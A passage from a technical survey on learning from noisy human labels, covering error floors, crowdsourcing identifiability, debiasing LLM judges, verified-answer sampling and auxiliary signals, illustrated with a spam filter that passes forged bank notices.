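| Labels that contradict the perfect filter | 26% | 17.4% |
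| Floor | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The labels become more accurate, and the trained filter fits them much better, but its true error is still 20%. Measured against the labels, its lead over the perfect filter grows from 4 points to 14. Majority voting can remove a floor caused by the surrogate loss, as Cheng and Duchi proved, but not one caused by mistakes the labellers share.

Individual labels can provide more information than their majority vote. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard model of crowdsourcing, gives each annotator a fixed matrix of error rates and assumes that annotators' errors are independent of one another given the true answer. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the labels determine these matrices if at least three annotators label enough of the same items and each matrix has an inverse.

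A simple case shows why three annotators are enough. Suppose there are two classes, and annotator i is right with probability aᵢ whatever the true class. Then for two annotators i and j,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Therefore (2a_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and A is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The data are the same whether all three are mostly right or all three are mostly wrong with the classes swapped, so ruling out the second case requires an assumption.

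If error rates vary between inputs, each input needs several labels. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) prove in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that, with C classes, 2C − 1 labels per input are necessary and sufficient, again up to swapping the classes. *InstanT* (2023) gives the same threshold for two classes, which is three labels. Three makes sense because there are three unknowns (η, ρ₀ and ρ₁), and the number of positive labels among m has m free probabilities. Estimating those probabilities still takes many inputs with the same rates.

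Suppose half of all bank notices are forged and half are genuine, and people mark 40% of the forged ones and 5% of the genuine ones as spam. Three labels per notice are enough to recover both rates. If the developer also assumes that people mark forged notices as spam more often than genuine ones, a notice with one "spam" label out of three has a 76% probability of being forged, even though most of the people who labelled it called it genuine. But in the running example every notice in the group is forged, so the developer can recover only a single rate of 40%, which could be the rate for forged or genuine notices.

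These methods are also demanding in practice. A task with 1,000 classes would need 1,999 labels per input. Nguyen and colleagues therefore generate extra labels from similar inputs, but this does not help if people make the same mistake on all of them. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) considers training a classifier and the annotators' error matrices together, but infinitely many combinations can fit the labels equally well. The paper's conditions for a unique answer include having, for each class, inputs that almost certainly belong to it and an annotator who can reliably tell it from the others, as a bank employee could for forged notices.

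### Separating bias from quality in comparisons

Comparisons have a similar problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines attempts to correct for a judge's preference for long answers. Its judges are language models, but the algebra also applies to people. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, it may be better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. More comparisons do not help, because raising the quality of every long answer by any amount and lowering the length bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A correction fitted to the comparisons therefore depends on a prior assumption, normally that length and quality are unrelated.

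Showing judges the same content in a short and a long version removes the ambiguity. If the long version wins 73% of the time, the bonus is 1, provided the extra words do not change the quality. Xu and colleagues also test corrections against a small set of trusted answers before using them. With ten or more trusted answers, they approved no harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though the sample was consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

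### Checking labels against verified answers

A developer who can ask the bank about individual notices can test people's labels directly. If the developer knows that all the notices have the same correct answer, one check is enough. Otherwise, the developer can check a sample of notices and take the majority result. About 65 checks give a 95% chance of telling whether people label 40% or 60% of the notices correctly. Telling 49% from 51% with the same reliability takes about 6,800.

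These figures apply when the developer already suspects bank notices. If the developer checks random emails instead, about 325 checks will include 65 notices on average. If the developer has no suspicion, divides email into 100 groups and wants 95% confidence that all 100 verdicts are right, each group needs about 260 checks, or 26,000 in total.

Checking the trained filter's answers takes less work to find the problem. The filter is right about advertisements and newsletters, so all its errors are on forged notices, and 14 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. If forged notices made up only 0.1% of email, finding one with the same probability would take about 3,000 checks. Once the developer has found the group, relabelling it removes the floor.

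Verified answers can also help choose a loss correction. Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest training one predictor on the plentiful human labels for each plausible error matrix, then picking the predictor that does best on a verified sample. This works only if one of the matrices is close to the true one.

### How many verified answers can a biased judge save?

Cheap labels might at least reduce the number of verified answers needed to measure a model's accuracy. The usual method scores the model against cheap labels on a large sample, then corrects the result by the average error in those scores, measured on a small verified sample. In the running example, the filter that passes forgeries agrees with human labels on 78% of emails, and the correction adds about 2 points, giving its true accuracy of 80%.

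Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate the possible saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Let r be the correlation between the true score (1 if the model is right) and the cheap score (1 if the label agrees with the model). However many cheap labels there are, they can multiply the effective number of verified answers by at most

1/(1 − r²).

No unbiased method that treats the two scores as a black box does better. In the running example r² is 0.047, so 100 verified answers combined with human labels give at most the precision of 105 verified answers alone. Human labels provide little information about where this filter is wrong, because they agree with it 82.5% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

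In their main theorem, Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor is at most 2 when a judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. A judge can come close to that limit. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge catches all its mistakes but wrongly rejects an equal number of right answers, the factor is 1.8. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons with yes-or-no scores, they found factors above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

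A more accurate judge can save more. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 20. Choosing what to verify can also help. In the running example, the filter is always right or always wrong within each group, so a developer who knows this needs only one check per group.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. With the rates above, the filter's accuracy is (0.78 − 0.60)/(0.825 − 0.60) = 0.80, the correct value. But the rates depend on the model under evaluation, so applying the same ones to the perfect filter, which agrees with human labels on 74% of emails, would put its accuracy at 62%.

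### Program tests, proofs and measured outcomes

Some tasks have a source of answers that does not rely on human judgement, such as running a program or waiting for a medical outcome. Rodriguez Dominguez states a proposition about such auxiliary channels. Let S_A be the outside signal:

- If S_A carries information about the true target that the human label S lacks, so that I(Y*; S_A | S) > 0, the floor with both signals is no higher than with labels alone.
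- The floor is strictly lower if the rate–distortion function is strictly decreasing over the relevant range.
- If S_A resolves all the uncertainty that S leaves about the target, the floor is zero.

The proof uses the identity I(Y*; S, S_A) = I(Y*; S) + I(Y*; S_A | S) and the fact that more information permits a lower error. But its "floor" is the rate–distortion bound, which wrongly leaves out what a predictor learns from the input. Even a correct bound of this kind would describe what the best learner could achieve, and a particular learner's error falls only if training makes good use of the signal.

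Suppose the bank supplies the correct answer for every notice, and training weights these answers by w and human labels by 1 − w. The filter switches to "spam" only if 0.6(1 − w) < 0.4(1 − w) + w, which requires w > 1/6. Below that, the floor is still 0.20, even though the training data contain every correct answer. Similarly, a perfect signal made no difference to the mixture in the HumanEval experiment.

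An informative signal can even make the trained filter worse. Suppose an automatic blocklist flags 95% of all spam but also 80% of newsletters, and training gives it the same weight as human labels. The combined share of "spam" labels is then 67.5% for forged notices and 55% for newsletters. Because both shares exceed 50%, the filter now blocks both kinds of email, and its true error rises from 20% to 30%. A learner given the error rates of both sources would do better with the blocklist than without it.

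### Signals that cover part of the goal

A signal that is correct wherever it applies can still leave a floor elsewhere. Suppose half of the forged notices carry one bank's name, and that bank's records replace the human labels on those notices in training. If the filter can tell the banks apart, the floor falls to 0.10, because the filter still learns from human labels on the other half. If it cannot, the floor disappears, because 70% of the labels across all forged notices are now "spam".

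How the covered cases are selected also matters. If the bank checks only the notices that people report, it confirms the 40% of labels that were right and never sees the 60% that were wrong, so the floor stays at 0.20. Medical outcomes can have this problem if doctors order the decisive test only for patients they already suspect of having the disease.

For programs, the gap is often a property that the tests don't measure. Suppose two programs pass every test, but one has a security hole, and raters who miss the hole prefer that program because it is shorter. Training on tests and ratings together will select the insecure program, and more tests of the same kind will not change this. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but if the specification leaves out security, training will still select the insecure program.

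### Estimating a floor

A verified random sample gives a range for a trained model's excess risk. The excess risk is at most the model's true risk, since the best predictor in the class cannot have a risk below zero. It is at least the amount by which any other predictor in the class does better. In the running example, 400 checks would put the filter's error at about 20%, give or take 4 points. A filter that also blocks the bank notices would make no errors on the same sample, so nearly all of that error is excess risk.

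For less obvious cases, the developer can compare a copy of the model trained on human labels with one trained on verified answers, as in the CIFAR-10N experiment. Only inputs on which the copies disagree affect the difference in their error rates, so only those need checking:

difference in true error = share of inputs where they disagree × (share of those that the verified copy gets right − share that the human-trained copy gets right).

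If the copies disagree on 4% of 10,000 inputs, checking those 400 measures the difference to within about 0.4 points. Checking inputs at random would take about 1,500 checks to reach a margin of even 1 point.

The difference estimates the floor only if both copies are close to their limits. Extrapolating from smaller training sets requires an assumption about how the error changes as the set grows. In the running example, the error dips below the floor before rising back, so a curve fitted to the early results would underestimate the floor. Anahtarci's certificates don't need verified answers, but they concern the worst case over a set of possible targets, not the floor for a particular target.

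The verified answers must also be right. Suppose the experts who supply them are fooled by 30% of the forged notices. Then the filter that passes forgeries appears to have 14% error and the perfect filter 6%, so the estimated floor is 0.08 instead of 0.20. If the experts were fooled by half of the forgeries, the estimate would be zero.

In simulations in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025), methods that assume perfect human annotations showed the same weakness, giving substantially biased results when the annotations contained errors. Nakamura's alternative uses several imperfect annotations of each text, but it requires that the errors depend on neither the true answer nor the content. Forged notices would violate this requirement, which researchers can test by labelling a few texts themselves.

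The estimated floor applies only to the mix of inputs in the sample. If forged notices fell from 20% of email to 5%, the floor would fall to 0.05 without any change in the filter or the labels. It would rise if forgers learned that the filter lets their notices through and sent more of them.
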